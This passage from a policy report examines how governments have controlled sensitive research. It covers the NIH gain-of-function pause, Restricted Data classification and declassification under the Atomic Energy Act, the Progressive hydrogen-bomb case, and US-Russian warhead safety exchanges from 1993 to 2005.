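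NIH did not really dispute this. In a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said that leaders had asked NIAID for every project that could meet the definition, but that staff had "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli told them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to follow under the new policy.

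That is defensible for a pause of a few weeks, when missing a dangerous project might do more harm than delaying a safe one, but this pause has lasted about seventeen months and is still in force. Some of the other suspensions puzzled scientists because the projects involved no direct work with pathogens, only with the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses, according to a report in *Science* that 虎嗅网 carried in Chinese.

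Supporters of tighter control also disliked the list. Britschgi reported that it included almost no research on viruses, even though such research was the main reason for the executive order. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, accused the staff responsible for virology of failing to report projects that met the new definition. He believed there were dozens of them, on SARS, MERS and bird flu. Nobody has published a project-by-project check of his claim. If he is right, NIH held up tuberculosis research while riskier work on viruses continued.

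The 2026 policy could repeat this, because it uses much of the same language. Marc Lipsitch's view of the federal rules has become less favourable as they have changed. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), and he cautiously supported the 2025 order. SEJ reported that he worries nobody can predict whether the 2026 version will prove too loose or too strict.

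Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. She also pointed out, in the report 虎嗅网 carried, that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. Allen Segal of the microbiology society was milder. He told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the policy was a step toward holding other countries to American safety standards, but that at home he would prefer investment in safe facilities and training to bans.

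Gronvall's claim about intent is hard to test, and the policy's vague definitions and heavy penalties could discourage research whatever its drafters intended. This is still a prediction, because the policy is less than five months old and no one has published a count of researchers who have changed topics because of it.

### What the low numbers could mean

Four referrals in about eight years could mean that agencies missed many proposals they should have sent. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article from a campaign group, draws that conclusion from the first three referrals. Ebright's estimate of dozens of unreported projects is not a fair comparison, because he applied the 2025 definition, which is broader than the one the panel used. The 21 projects identified for the 2014 pause are not a fair comparison either, because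 the 2017 framework set a higher threshold for review and exempted surveillance and vaccine production.

Low numbers could also mean that the system changes or deters risky proposals before anyone fills in a referral. Some evidence supports this. GAO described in 2026 how, when NIAID's committee decides that a proposal needs the panel's review, it tells the researchers that they can go ahead with the review, change or remove the risky part, or submit a new proposal. Many scientists would presumably rather change an experiment than wait for a secret panel. Others may never propose such work, and neither group would appear on the HHS list.

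NIAID could show how often this happens by publishing how many proposals its committee has considered and how many researchers then changed or withdrew their plans. If 50 researchers had done so, early redesign could plausibly explain why there were only four referrals, but that explanation would be hard to believe if only two had. The figures need not reveal anything dangerous. The federal programme that regulates the most hazardous agents already publishes how many restricted experiments it reviews, approves and denies.

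Independent reviewers could look for missed cases by rereading a random sample of funded proposals that NIAID never referred, without knowing what its staff had concluded. If they read 300 and found no misses, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the unreferred proposals were misses. They could also check published papers for results that met the definition, although hindsight might lead them to blame staff for outcomes that nobody could reasonably have expected.

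Deterrence is harder to measure because a project that nobody proposes leaves no record. Researchers could compare applications for work on affected pathogens with applications for work on similar, unaffected ones before and after a rule changed, and ask scientists why they had switched. They would also need to know what kind of work had disappeared, because a rule should deter people from making a pandemic virus but not from studying tuberculosis. Deterring tuberculosis research causes wrongful withholding that no record of refusals would show.

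The random audits that the 2026 policy allows could supply part of the missing evidence, if the new review body carries them out and publishes what it finds.

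## How Restricted Data classification decides and how long its secrets lasted

Restricted Data stays secret until officials declassify it, and they have declassified a great deal over time. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* cites a mid-1990s Energy Department assessment that the government had declassified all its basic nuclear science by 1953 and everything on civilian nuclear power by 1959, but only about half of its weapons technology by 1993. These dates show how long officials chose to keep information secret, not how long secrecy kept rivals from building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years before the earliest of these dates.

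### What the law makes secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
- the production of special nuclear material
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

Special nuclear material is, roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium. Either can fuel a reactor or, if concentrated enough, a bomb. The definition of Restricted Data excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

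Most government secrets are classified under a presidential order, which requires an official to decide that the information needs protection. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it is created, without any such decision. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase appears in the Atomic Energy Act. A private citizen who creates such information could be prosecuted for sharing it if she meant to injure the United States or had reason to expect that result.

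Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, adds that she might have no right to keep her own notes. But Energy Department witnesses noted in hearings for the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the Act does not forbid possession alone.

Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, was narrower. It left basic science unrestricted and let officials restrict only related technical information. His committee dropped the distinction because members could not find a workable line between the two. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada also made them more willing to keep everything secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime bomb programme), had leaked that news while the committee was at work. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history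 of nuclear secrecy, suggests that the category of Restricted Data might never have existed without the leak. Congress eventually made the whole subject secret and gave a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of deciding what to release, which the Energy Department does today.

### How officials decide

Classifiers normally work from classification guides, which list topics and give a ruling on each, rather than from the Act's definition. In the mid-1990s the Energy Department had about 50 guides at headquarters and about 800 local ones, covering thousands of topics. The department's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present (RDD-7)* lists what the government has declassified and gives an idea of how finely it divides the subject. The list has separate headings for centrifuge and laser separation of uranium, and for experimental breeder reactors and fusion reactors.

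Suppose an engineer at a weapons laboratory writes a report on a new pump. A colleague trained as a classifier looks up the report's topics in the relevant guide and marks the report accordingly. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the rule in force since January 2019, allows such classifiers to apply only existing rulings. If no guide covers the pump, the department's Director of Classification must decide whether the information fits the Act's definition. An earlier version of the rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information*, required people to protect possible Restricted Data as at least Confidential, the lowest classification level, while they waited for an answer.

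The "born secret" doctrine has no effect until somebody recognises that a piece of information falls under it. For information that private people create, rules issued in 1998 required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to make that decision personally and in writing.

People need a security clearance and a work-related reason to read Restricted Data. After 1954 the AEC offered a Q clearance, which covered every level of secrecy, and an L clearance, which covered only Confidential information. The L clearance required a simpler check of government records, which made it easier for companies to get the information they needed to build reactors. Sharing Restricted Data with another government requires a formal agreement for cooperation, although countries have shared much unclassified knowledge about reactor safety in other ways.

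To declassify information, the government must find that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1946 Act was stricter and required that publication not adversely affect defence and security at all. Almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little, and the AEC's second director of classification found it hard to ever conclude that a release would do no harm. In terms of the rule for release given earlier, the 1946 wording ignored $B$, the benefit lost by withholding something harmless. The word "undue" lets officials accept a small risk for a large benefit.

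The AEC had been making such comparisons anyway. In 1950 it applied fixed rules to weapons, basic science and industrial exchange with other countries. For everything else, it asked whether release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. That test is sensible in a race but works less well for shared dangers, because a way of preventing reactor accidents might help both sides equally and so fail the test.

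Reviewing every paper would have been impractical, so in 1948 the AEC listed fields of research that were unlikely to involve secrets. Laboratory directors could release reports in those fields themselves, without formal review. More than half the technical papers that AEC laboratories published in 1949 were released this way.

Restricted Data never expires, while other secret records become public automatically after a set period unless officials exempt them. Since October 1998, the U.S. Code has required agencies to check those other records page by page for Restricted Data before releasing them. Since 2013, the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* has let officials return some weapon-design information to the category after moving it to the military's ordinary classification system. The Department of Energy marked the 2002 edition of its list of declassified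 topics for official use only and released it after a freedom of information request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*.

### The first declassification programme, 1945–1946

The government published its first large release, the Smyth Report, on August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It was a general account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. He and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, allowed an item in only if it passed three tests:

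- It helped readers understand the project, or it would be useful to American scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it or could guess it.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small team could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. (The team could have 15 members, no more than five of them senior.)

The 15-person rule is an unusually concrete way to estimate the value of secrecy. If 15 good scientists could find a fact in a year, withholding it delays a rival with such a team available by about a year at most.

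In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists included Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The committee finished its first report in less than three weeks. The members thought there were probably good reasons to control much scientific information closely if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would "weaken us disastrously" over about twenty years. The right amount of secrecy therefore depended on a forecast of war, which physicists were not especially qualified to make.

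The committee listed eight reasons to release information and three to withhold it. Most of the reasons for release concerned progress in science and technology, including military technology. Information could also be released if outsiders already largely knew it or could easily get it through theory or a minor experiment. The reasons for withholding were harm to military security, a weaker American position in international talks, and damage to patents. Members considered but rejected "information that cannot be kept secret" as another reason for release. They gave the criteria no fixed weights and expected their importance to change with events.

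They then sorted the project's topics into those to release at once, consider releasing or keep secret. President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide followed on March 30, 1946. For each document, the director of the organisation responsible for it and a scientist in the field both had to agree that it was safe to release, and an officer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee made the final decision. At first the Army blocked anything the guide did not expressly list as unclassified. Scientists complained that the guide was supposed to leave details to the reviewers, and the Army gave way.

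By the end of 1946 the programme had released about 500 documents, out of a wartime total that the House Committee on Government Operations put at hundreds of thousands. Later reviews were much larger.

| Review | Documents reviewed | Declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | about 1,200 | more than 1,000 (recommended) | over 80% |
| 1955–1956 | 30,773 | 10,916 | 35% |
| 1957 | 18,677 | 9,076 | 49% |
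| 1971–1978 | about 2,782,000 | about 1,457,000 | 52% |

These shares do not measure how much the government had wrongly withheld. In the 1950s the AEC had just loosened its guides to help power companies, and the old rules had probably kept many of the reports secret for good reason. The 1947 figure is high, perhaps because directors sent the easy cases first.

### Errors in both directions

The 1970s review produced an estimate of how often reviewers released documents they should have withheld, which biological research review lacks. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, which is about 470 per person per day, or roughly one a minute. A single reviewer could release a document, although the AEC usually required two, and reviewers sometimes ruled on subjects outside their field.

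In May 1978 a visitor without a clearance found a report containing significant weapon-design information in the open section of the Los Alamos library. He found another a year later. GAO concluded that 6 percent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos in 1973 should have stayed secret. The Energy Department put the error rate for the whole declassification programme at between 1 and 3 percent, or about 15,000 to 44,000 documents. In 1979 the department ordered its staff to protect everything the programme had released as if it were still secret, although people had already read some of it.

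Nobody has a comparable figure for wrongful withholding, though some of it was deliberate. In 1947 and 1948, AEC officials withheld documents about radiation experiments on people, partly for public relations and fear of lawsuits. In some of those experiments, scientists had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their knowledge or consent (Harris, 2021, *How nuclear information has been hidden*). The Energy Department released information on the experiments in the 1990s, under Secretary Hazel O'Leary. A reviewer who works for the organisation at fault has a reason to judge the records too dangerous to release.

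### Fusion research opens

Controlled fusion is the attempt to generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. The research that AIP describes grew out of the hydrogen bomb programmes of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and began in secret in all three. There was also a practical worry that a working fusion reactor would give off neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium.

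The American fusion programme, Project Sherwood, started in 1951. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, unexpectedly gave a lecture on fusion at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre. He described six years of Soviet work to about 300 physicists, who learned that it was very similar to their own, according to *60 years ago*, an article by ITER, the international fusion project in France.

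American officials moved more slowly. That September the Atomic Energy Commission discussed a staff proposal to open basic fusion research, and Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, argued for declassifying less. The Sherwood Fusion Theory Conference's *Sherwood's roots* describes a meeting in a Berkeley cinema in February 1957 that was still secret.

By then the case for secrecy was weak. Countries could already make plutonium in fission reactors, and governments were releasing information about how to build them. Fusion was also proving much harder than its supporters had hoped. The United States and Britain approved a joint declassification guide in January 1958.

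In the same month, British scientists announced a success with a fusion machine called Zeta, a claim they later had to withdraw. ITER's *Sixty years ago* treats the withdrawal as a lesson in why fusion needed to come out of secrecy. That seems fair, since outside scientists have little chance to catch a closed programme's mistakes.

On August 30, 1958, the American and British governments announced that they were declassifying their entire fusion programmes. The Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958) reported that both governments expected openness to bring useful fusion power closer. Soviet scientists presented their work at the United Nations conference that opened in Geneva two days later. Time's *Monster Conference* noted that the AEC had published a 216-page history of Project Sherwood.

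Secrecy had lasted about seven years. It had not kept the main ideas from the Soviet Union, because Soviet physicists had thought of them too, so for much of that time the three countries paid separately for the same research. But the AEC might well have decided differently if fusion had worked. The government also did not declassify every approach to fusion in 1958. Inertial confinement, in which powerful lasers compress small pellets of fuel, is closer to weapon design, and most of the classified research on it stayed secret until O'Leary released it in the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

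### Private enrichment research closes

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which separate the forms of uranium by spinning it as a gas. The wartime enrichment plants were enormous, but AEC officials worried that centrifuges might produce bomb material cheaply in small plants that would be easy to hide. They could not simply refuse the companies, because European firms had done much of the recent work and American ones would fall behind.

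The AEC already gave companies access to some reactor secrets if they accepted its security rules. In April 1961 it applied those rules to private centrifuge research, whether or not a company wanted any government secrets. Later in the decade it asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did.

Lawyers at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were not entirely sure of its legal authority. They drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, to cover Restricted Data that private companies had created. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, told them that if Congress had meant to grant such a drastic power, he would have expected it to say so expressly. After the AEC published a draft in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called it an unconstitutional interference with free speech.

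The AEC tried to answer the criticism by defining the secret topics more precisely, but its own staff objected that more precise definitions left loopholes. Biosafety rules have the same difficulty, as their change from a list of agents to a judgement of risk showed. In January 1969 the AEC postponed Part 26 for the last time. It went back to signing unpaid contracts in which companies agreed to secrecy, so it never had to prove that it could control the information without their consent.

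The government first used its 1998 procedure for classifying privately generated information on June 26, 2001, when the Secretary of Energy ruled that certain information about SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. In 2021, the Federation of American Scientists described this as the most recent case.

Fusion and enrichment both had the potential to provide cheap electricity, and foreign scientists were working on both. The main difference was that enrichment leads directly to bomb material. American secrecy could not protect the centrifuge everywhere, however. The Netherlands was also keeping European centrifuge designs secret, but in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch contractor with legitimate access to them, copied the designs and took them to Pakistan. Pakistan used the technology to make material for nuclear weapons.

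### What secrecy did to rivals

The best evidence that secrecy can delay a bomb comes from before the Atomic Energy Act. In 1940 scientists in the United States agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission, including a measurement that showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Some historians doubt that the mistake was decisive, because another German physicist noticed the problem and the army still considered sufficiently pure graphite too expensive.

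By withholding their results, the scientists also revealed that the results mattered. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, looked through foreign journals and found that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet device largely copied it. Rules about publication could not have stopped Fuchs, because the project had given him access. The historian David Holloway has estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If that is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly to about 1951, and Soviet engineers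 would have spent some of that time finding uranium and building plants anyway.

The physicist Hans Bethe thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secret, but that the hydrogen bomb had one to protect. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out its key idea in 1951. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same general kind in 1955, and Britain, China and France all had hydrogen bombs by 1968. So the United States kept the secret from its strongest rival for about four years, although the public did not learn it until 1979.

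In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a country could get in designing a nuclear weapon without access to secret information. The name referred to whichever country might build a bomb next. The laboratory hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive from published sources. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it and laboratory staff calculated the result. They finished in 1967 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged the design credible.

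Nobody built the device, and the physicists did not have to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had two decades of declassified science to read. The result is therefore little evidence about whether secrecy was worthwhile in 1946. By the mid-1960s, though, secrecy was probably not much of an obstacle to a first bomb design for any country with a few good physicists.

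A 1997 Energy Department review similarly concluded that classification may delay a country's first simple nuclear weapon but cannot prevent it. Classification can, however, add significantly to the time and cost of developing more advanced weapons. The reviewers also recommended ending the "born secret" doctrine and letting the Secretary of Energy designate what is Restricted Data, but Congress has not made these changes.

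### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist and activist with little training in physics and no security clearance. He had interviewed weapons scientists and read published sources, including an encyclopaedia article by Teller. The government sued, and on March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary order against publication. He wrote that most judges, if forced to choose, would put the right to continued life above freedom of the press.

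The government's lawyers argued that no correct description of the design existed in public, and to persuade the judge they had to say that Morland's was correct. Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore in a public statement that the article described the bomb's basic principles accurately in general terms. Before that, a foreign reader could not have been sure that an amateur had described the design correctly. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory asked the Senate to investigate the government's disclosures in the case, and the Energy Department then classified their letter.

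Chuck Hansen, who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, thought Morland's ideas were easy to deduce from published material. He explained why in an 18-page letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government moved to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it, but the *Madison Press Connection* published the whole letter on September 16, 1979. Once the information was public, the government dropped its case.

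No appeals court ruled on Warren's order, so it is still unsettled whether the Constitution allows the "born secret" doctrine. Warren had found the Act neither too vague nor too broad, but he did not expressly address the doctrine. Mary Cheh, a law professor, argued in 1980 that applying the Act to private information would almost certainly violate the First Amendment, because the definition covers harmless information as well as dangerous information. It might cover, for example, a study showing that nuclear workers had a higher risk of cancer.

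Energy Department officials nevertheless told Congress that the Act had been effective, since a court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether the threat of using the law was a better weapon than the law itself. Fygi replied that this "may very well be true". McCloskey thought the threat weighed most heavily on government scientists, who are easier to convict under the Act than private citizens. In September 1980 the government confirmed that it would not prosecute anyone.

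### Control of the material

After the war Oppenheimer argued for a system that focused more on nuclear materials than on knowledge in documents. The costs of the Manhattan Project support his argument, because a rival with a complete set of the bomb drawings would still have had to build the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. The sites of those plants, Oak Ridge and Hanford, received more than four-fifths of the money, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent.

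The United States began to rely on safeguards in 1954. The 1946 Act had treated help with reactors as help with bombs. The 1954 Act allowed American companies to supply reactors abroad, on condition that safeguards would keep the material out of weapons. Officials could then release reactor technology that they would otherwise have had to keep secret. The safeguards did not always work. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

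Control of nuclear material probably explains some of the success that people credit to secrecy. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and points out that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone but a state having a nuclear weapon. But the Nth Country physicists had a credible design in 1967, and anyone could read about the hydrogen bomb in 1979. A lack of plutonium or enriched uranium better explains why no terrorist group has built a bomb since.

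The two kinds of control are hard to separate completely, because secrecy also helps to keep the material scarce. Around half of the government's information on separating uranium was still secret in 1989, and much of it would help a country make its own bomb material. Khan's theft did so much damage because the centrifuge designs he stole let Pakistan produce its own uranium for a bomb. With only a stolen bomb design, Pakistan would still have had to find the uranium.

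## How nuclear safety knowledge was shared with Russia and other states

The United States has several times considered helping a rival keep its nuclear weapons from exploding by accident or being used without orders. It gave Russia a good deal of help, mostly under an agreement that ran from 1995 to 2005. China and Pakistan got less, and neither got the American device they were thought to need most. Most of the published detail comes from scientists who took part in these programmes and wanted them to continue.

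### Telling Moscow about the locks

That device is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) describes it as a switch in the weapon's firing circuit that works only after someone enters the right numeric code. Most of these switches disable themselves after a set number of wrong guesses, and some then set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead.

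American engineers began fitting the locks in the early 1960s, mainly because of worries about weapons kept in allied European countries. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war just as easily, so the US government had reason to want Soviet weapons locked too.

Accounts differ on how much the United States told Moscow. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it shared basic designs, but officials told Sanger and Broad that it had shared ideas about such safeguards and not the technology. The officials' version fits the public record better. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, talked about the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. It is hard to know whether the speech had any effect, because Soviet engineers could have thought of a code lock themselves.

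The idea of a code lock is easy to separate from the engineering, so McNaughton could recommend locks without discussing how weapons are built. The difficult part is placing the lock so deep inside a weapon that a thief can't bypass it, and explaining how to do that requires explaining the weapon's design.

The United States went further with France, an ally. In secret talks that began in the early 1970s, French scientists described their approaches to a warhead, and American scientists told them whether they were on the right track. Officials called this "negative guidance" or "20 questions" and used it to get around legal limits on sharing weapons technology. It kept the Americans from volunteering a design, but it was a weak filter, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. The government had the same problem in the *Progressive* case,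 when it confirmed that an amateur's description of the hydrogen bomb was right.

### The symposia of 1993 and 1994

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to bring thousands of warheads home from other republics and dismantle many of them. Dismantling is the most dangerous time in a weapon's life, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article from Stanford's CISAC research centre by people who worked on the exchanges. As a weapon ages, its explosives become more or less sensitive, and its parts corrode or change shape. The US Congress paid for armoured blankets, stronger containers and better rail cars. But in December 1992 Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, asked his hosts at Los Alamos for direct, unclassified talks about the safety of the warheads themselves.

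The American laboratories waited months for Washington to respond. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos during those months, collected the memories of 22 Americans and Russians who worked on the programme in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*. David Nokes of Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, recalled that many officials still saw Russia as the enemy. He said that nobody in Washington was willing to refuse and a few people were willing to agree. Sandia set aside $1 million of its weapons money and started anyway.

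In April 1993 Nokes proposed a set of workshops on safety engineering in general, with nothing specific to weapons. The State and Energy Departments agreed. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Symposia* lists the topics that the laboratories settled with their Russian counterparts that July, which included risk analysis, transport, hazardous materials, human reliability and the translation of technical documents. Four symposia followed:

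| Place | Main subject | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Snezhinsk, Russia | Assessing risk; how equipment behaves in abnormal conditions | More than 170 experts |
| Albuquerque, United States | Accident-resistant containers and transport | About 85 experts |
| Sarov, Russia | Identifying and handling hazardous materials | 60 papers |
| Pleasanton, United States | Safety of high explosives | Not published |

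An engineer from a chemical plant would have recognised most of this. A speaker can explain, without describing the cargo, how to estimate the chance that a lorry fire reaches it.

The symposia also gave "our security people" a chance to see that scientists could talk without breaking any rules, said Rodion Voznyuk of the Snezhinsk laboratory. Evgeny Avrorin, from the same laboratory, traced that skill to 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear tests together. The Soviet side feared that the measuring cables would pick up stray signals containing secret information, but found it hard to explain the worry without revealing the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement didn't need.

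### What the 1994 agreement allowed

Both sides had always meant the symposia as a stopgap while their governments negotiated. On December 16, 1994, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. It took effect in June 1995 for five years. The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* and Russia lists three subjects on which their experts could exchange information:

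- the safety and security of warheads and their materials during dismantlement
- the protection of warheads and their components "through external means"
- published material about warhead design, and criteria for deciding what to publish in future

"External means" covers measures such as containers and vehicles, but apparently not changes inside a working warhead, such as a code lock in the firing circuit. More surprisingly, the two countries agreed to work out together what should be published, after decades of hiding warhead designs from each other.

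The parties could exchange only unclassified information, but the sender could mark some of it as sensitive. The recipient then had to restrict it to people who needed it for the exchange, and could not pass it to a third party without the sender's clear consent. Restricting access in this way later proved unworkable for the H5N1 papers, but in this exchange all the readers belonged to four government departments and six laboratories.

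Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov laboratory described three resulting categories of information. The two sides could never exchange the first, could share the second only with each other's specialists, and could share the third with anyone. Most of the programme's work was in the second category.

Topics had to pass several reviewers. A Coordinating Group drew up proposals for approval by a Steering Committee, which included the American energy and defence departments and their Russian counterparts. Both bodies decided by consensus, so any member could block a proposal. Each country also had its own controls. Several agencies reviewed American projects, a process Nokes found very cumbersome. In Russia, the atomic energy ministry wrote the details of the agreement under the general direction of the foreign ministry. Lev Ryabev, Mikhailov's deputy, said the scientists were professionals who "knew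 where the boundaries lay".

Clearance for a single talk could be informal. When Arkady Brish, a prominent Russian weapons engineer, was preparing a lecture in the United States, Mikhailov told him he could explain broad approaches but should not go into details. Under the agreement, the Steering Committee would write guidelines setting out formal procedures for sending information. Vorontsova counts those procedures among the programme's achievements, but the roundtable contains little about how reviewers applied them to particular papers.

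The agreement had no inspectors or penalties. The recipient promised to use what it learned only for the agreed purposes and to protect sensitive information under its own laws, and the two governments would settle any disagreement by talking. The Americans' only real protection was therefore to choose harmless subjects before they shared anything.

### What the laboratories exchanged

CISAC counts more than 100 joint projects. Participants most often mention one that dealt with high explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts and was dangerous to remove mechanically. At a workshop in Sarov in June 2000, specialists from the Livermore laboratory explained that they dissolved it with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common industrial solvent. A Russian participant called this a gift. The United States probably gave up very little by sharing it, since anyone could buy the solvent and a safer way to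 take a bomb apart does not make the bomb more powerful.

That workshop was also the first formal exchange on some of the dismantlement problems that had prompted Ilkaev's request in December 1992, seven and a half years earlier. Paul White of Los Alamos thought there might have been only one workshop on the subject because it was sensitive. German Smirnov of a Moscow weapons institute called storage and transport the least sensitive part of the programme. Work in that area went much faster and brought Russia rail cars, protective gear and tools for emergency teams. The pace of sharing seems to have depended more on how far a subject was from warhead design than on how dangerous the problem was.

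Some exchanges had little to do with weapons. After a wildfire in May 2000 destroyed more than 400 homes in Los Alamos and burned almost a third of the laboratory's land, the two sides held seminars on fires near nuclear sites, and the fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov visited each other. In 2010 Sarov fought a peat fire at the edge of its own nuclear complex. In a more technical exchange, Sandia and Smirnov's institute each developed a system for monitoring a warhead in its container, then tested each other's. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the two countries added more than 36 projects on nuclear terrorism, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*.

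The wider programme of laboratory contacts did help Russia maintain its arsenal, and the US government knew that it would. In March 1996 President Clinton approved cooperation meant to maintain the competence of the scientists responsible for both countries' stockpiles. He wanted Russia to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Russian leaders were more likely to do so if they trusted their scientists to look after the weapons without testing. The slides *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions* set out the rules that followed, which limited the work to unclassified topics and required scientists to avoid direct applications to warheads. Ryabev later said that joint work in computing and physics gave Russia no practical solutions for its warheads but had a positive effect on the people maintaining them. Such help is spillover in much the same sense as in AI, and the US government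 accepted it because it cared more about getting the test ban.

The sharing did not extend to modern high-speed computers. Russian officials left a meeting with O'Leary believing the United States would supply them, but the State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer. Russian resentment over this lasted for years.

Participants are confident that this work made both arsenals safer. CISAC reports that a Russian safety expert credited the exchanges with new federal regulations on weapons safety and emergency response. The CISAC article's writers also say that neither side put its nuclear secrets at risk. That is harder to accept on their word, because they had helped run the programme and a scientist would not necessarily find out if an intelligence service had learned something from a visit. Both governments renewed the agreement in 2000, when either could have let it lapse, which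 is better evidence that they were satisfied.

### Why the exchange ended in 2005

CISAC blames the two governments for the end of the cooperation. It says the US government added legal conditions and became more interested in arms control than safety, while the Russian government grew less willing to have American specialists at its nuclear sites.

In the roundtable, the participants are more critical of themselves. "We, the Americans, also took our eye off the ball," said Greg Mann of Sandia. When the two countries renewed the agreement, they extended it to cooperation on dismantlement, in wording that White called deliberately ambiguous. This let the laboratories start dozens of projects on transparency, or ways for one country to show another that it has taken a warhead apart. White said neither government ever put the results to practical use.

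Transparency is a much more sensitive subject than safety because an inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a warhead has to measure something about it, while a container can protect a warhead whatever is inside. Voznyuk found it difficult to stick to concepts. The authorities rejected both the work on computer models of dismantlement and the transparency effort. Meanwhile, more laboratories joined, including some that did not work on weapons, and programmes with other aims contributed money.

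Legal questions about liability made cooperation harder. The 1994 agreement had barred a recipient from suing over damage caused by information it received, but by the 2000s much of the work was done under contracts, and American officials raised new questions about liability. Voznyuk remembered politicians telling his side in 2003 not to sign any more contracts. After the agreement lapsed, the United States proposed separate documents on liability and intellectual property, but long talks never produced a legal basis for new contracts. Sandia finished its remaining work by 2009.

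Russia also came to need the exchange less. Yuri Barmakov, who ran Smirnov's institute, admitted that the first attractions were curiosity and money, when even a small American contract helped a great deal. By the early 2000s his institute could support itself. Vorontsova thought the programme had exhausted its original purpose, so some of the decline may not have been a failure.

### Pakistan and the limits of the law

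After September 2001 the Bush administration worried that terrorists might get hold of Pakistani weapons, and it debated whether to offer Pakistan permissive action links. Many government nuclear experts favoured the idea. According to Sanger and Broad, a legal analysis found that any aid to Pakistan's weapons programme, even protective equipment, would break both American and international law.

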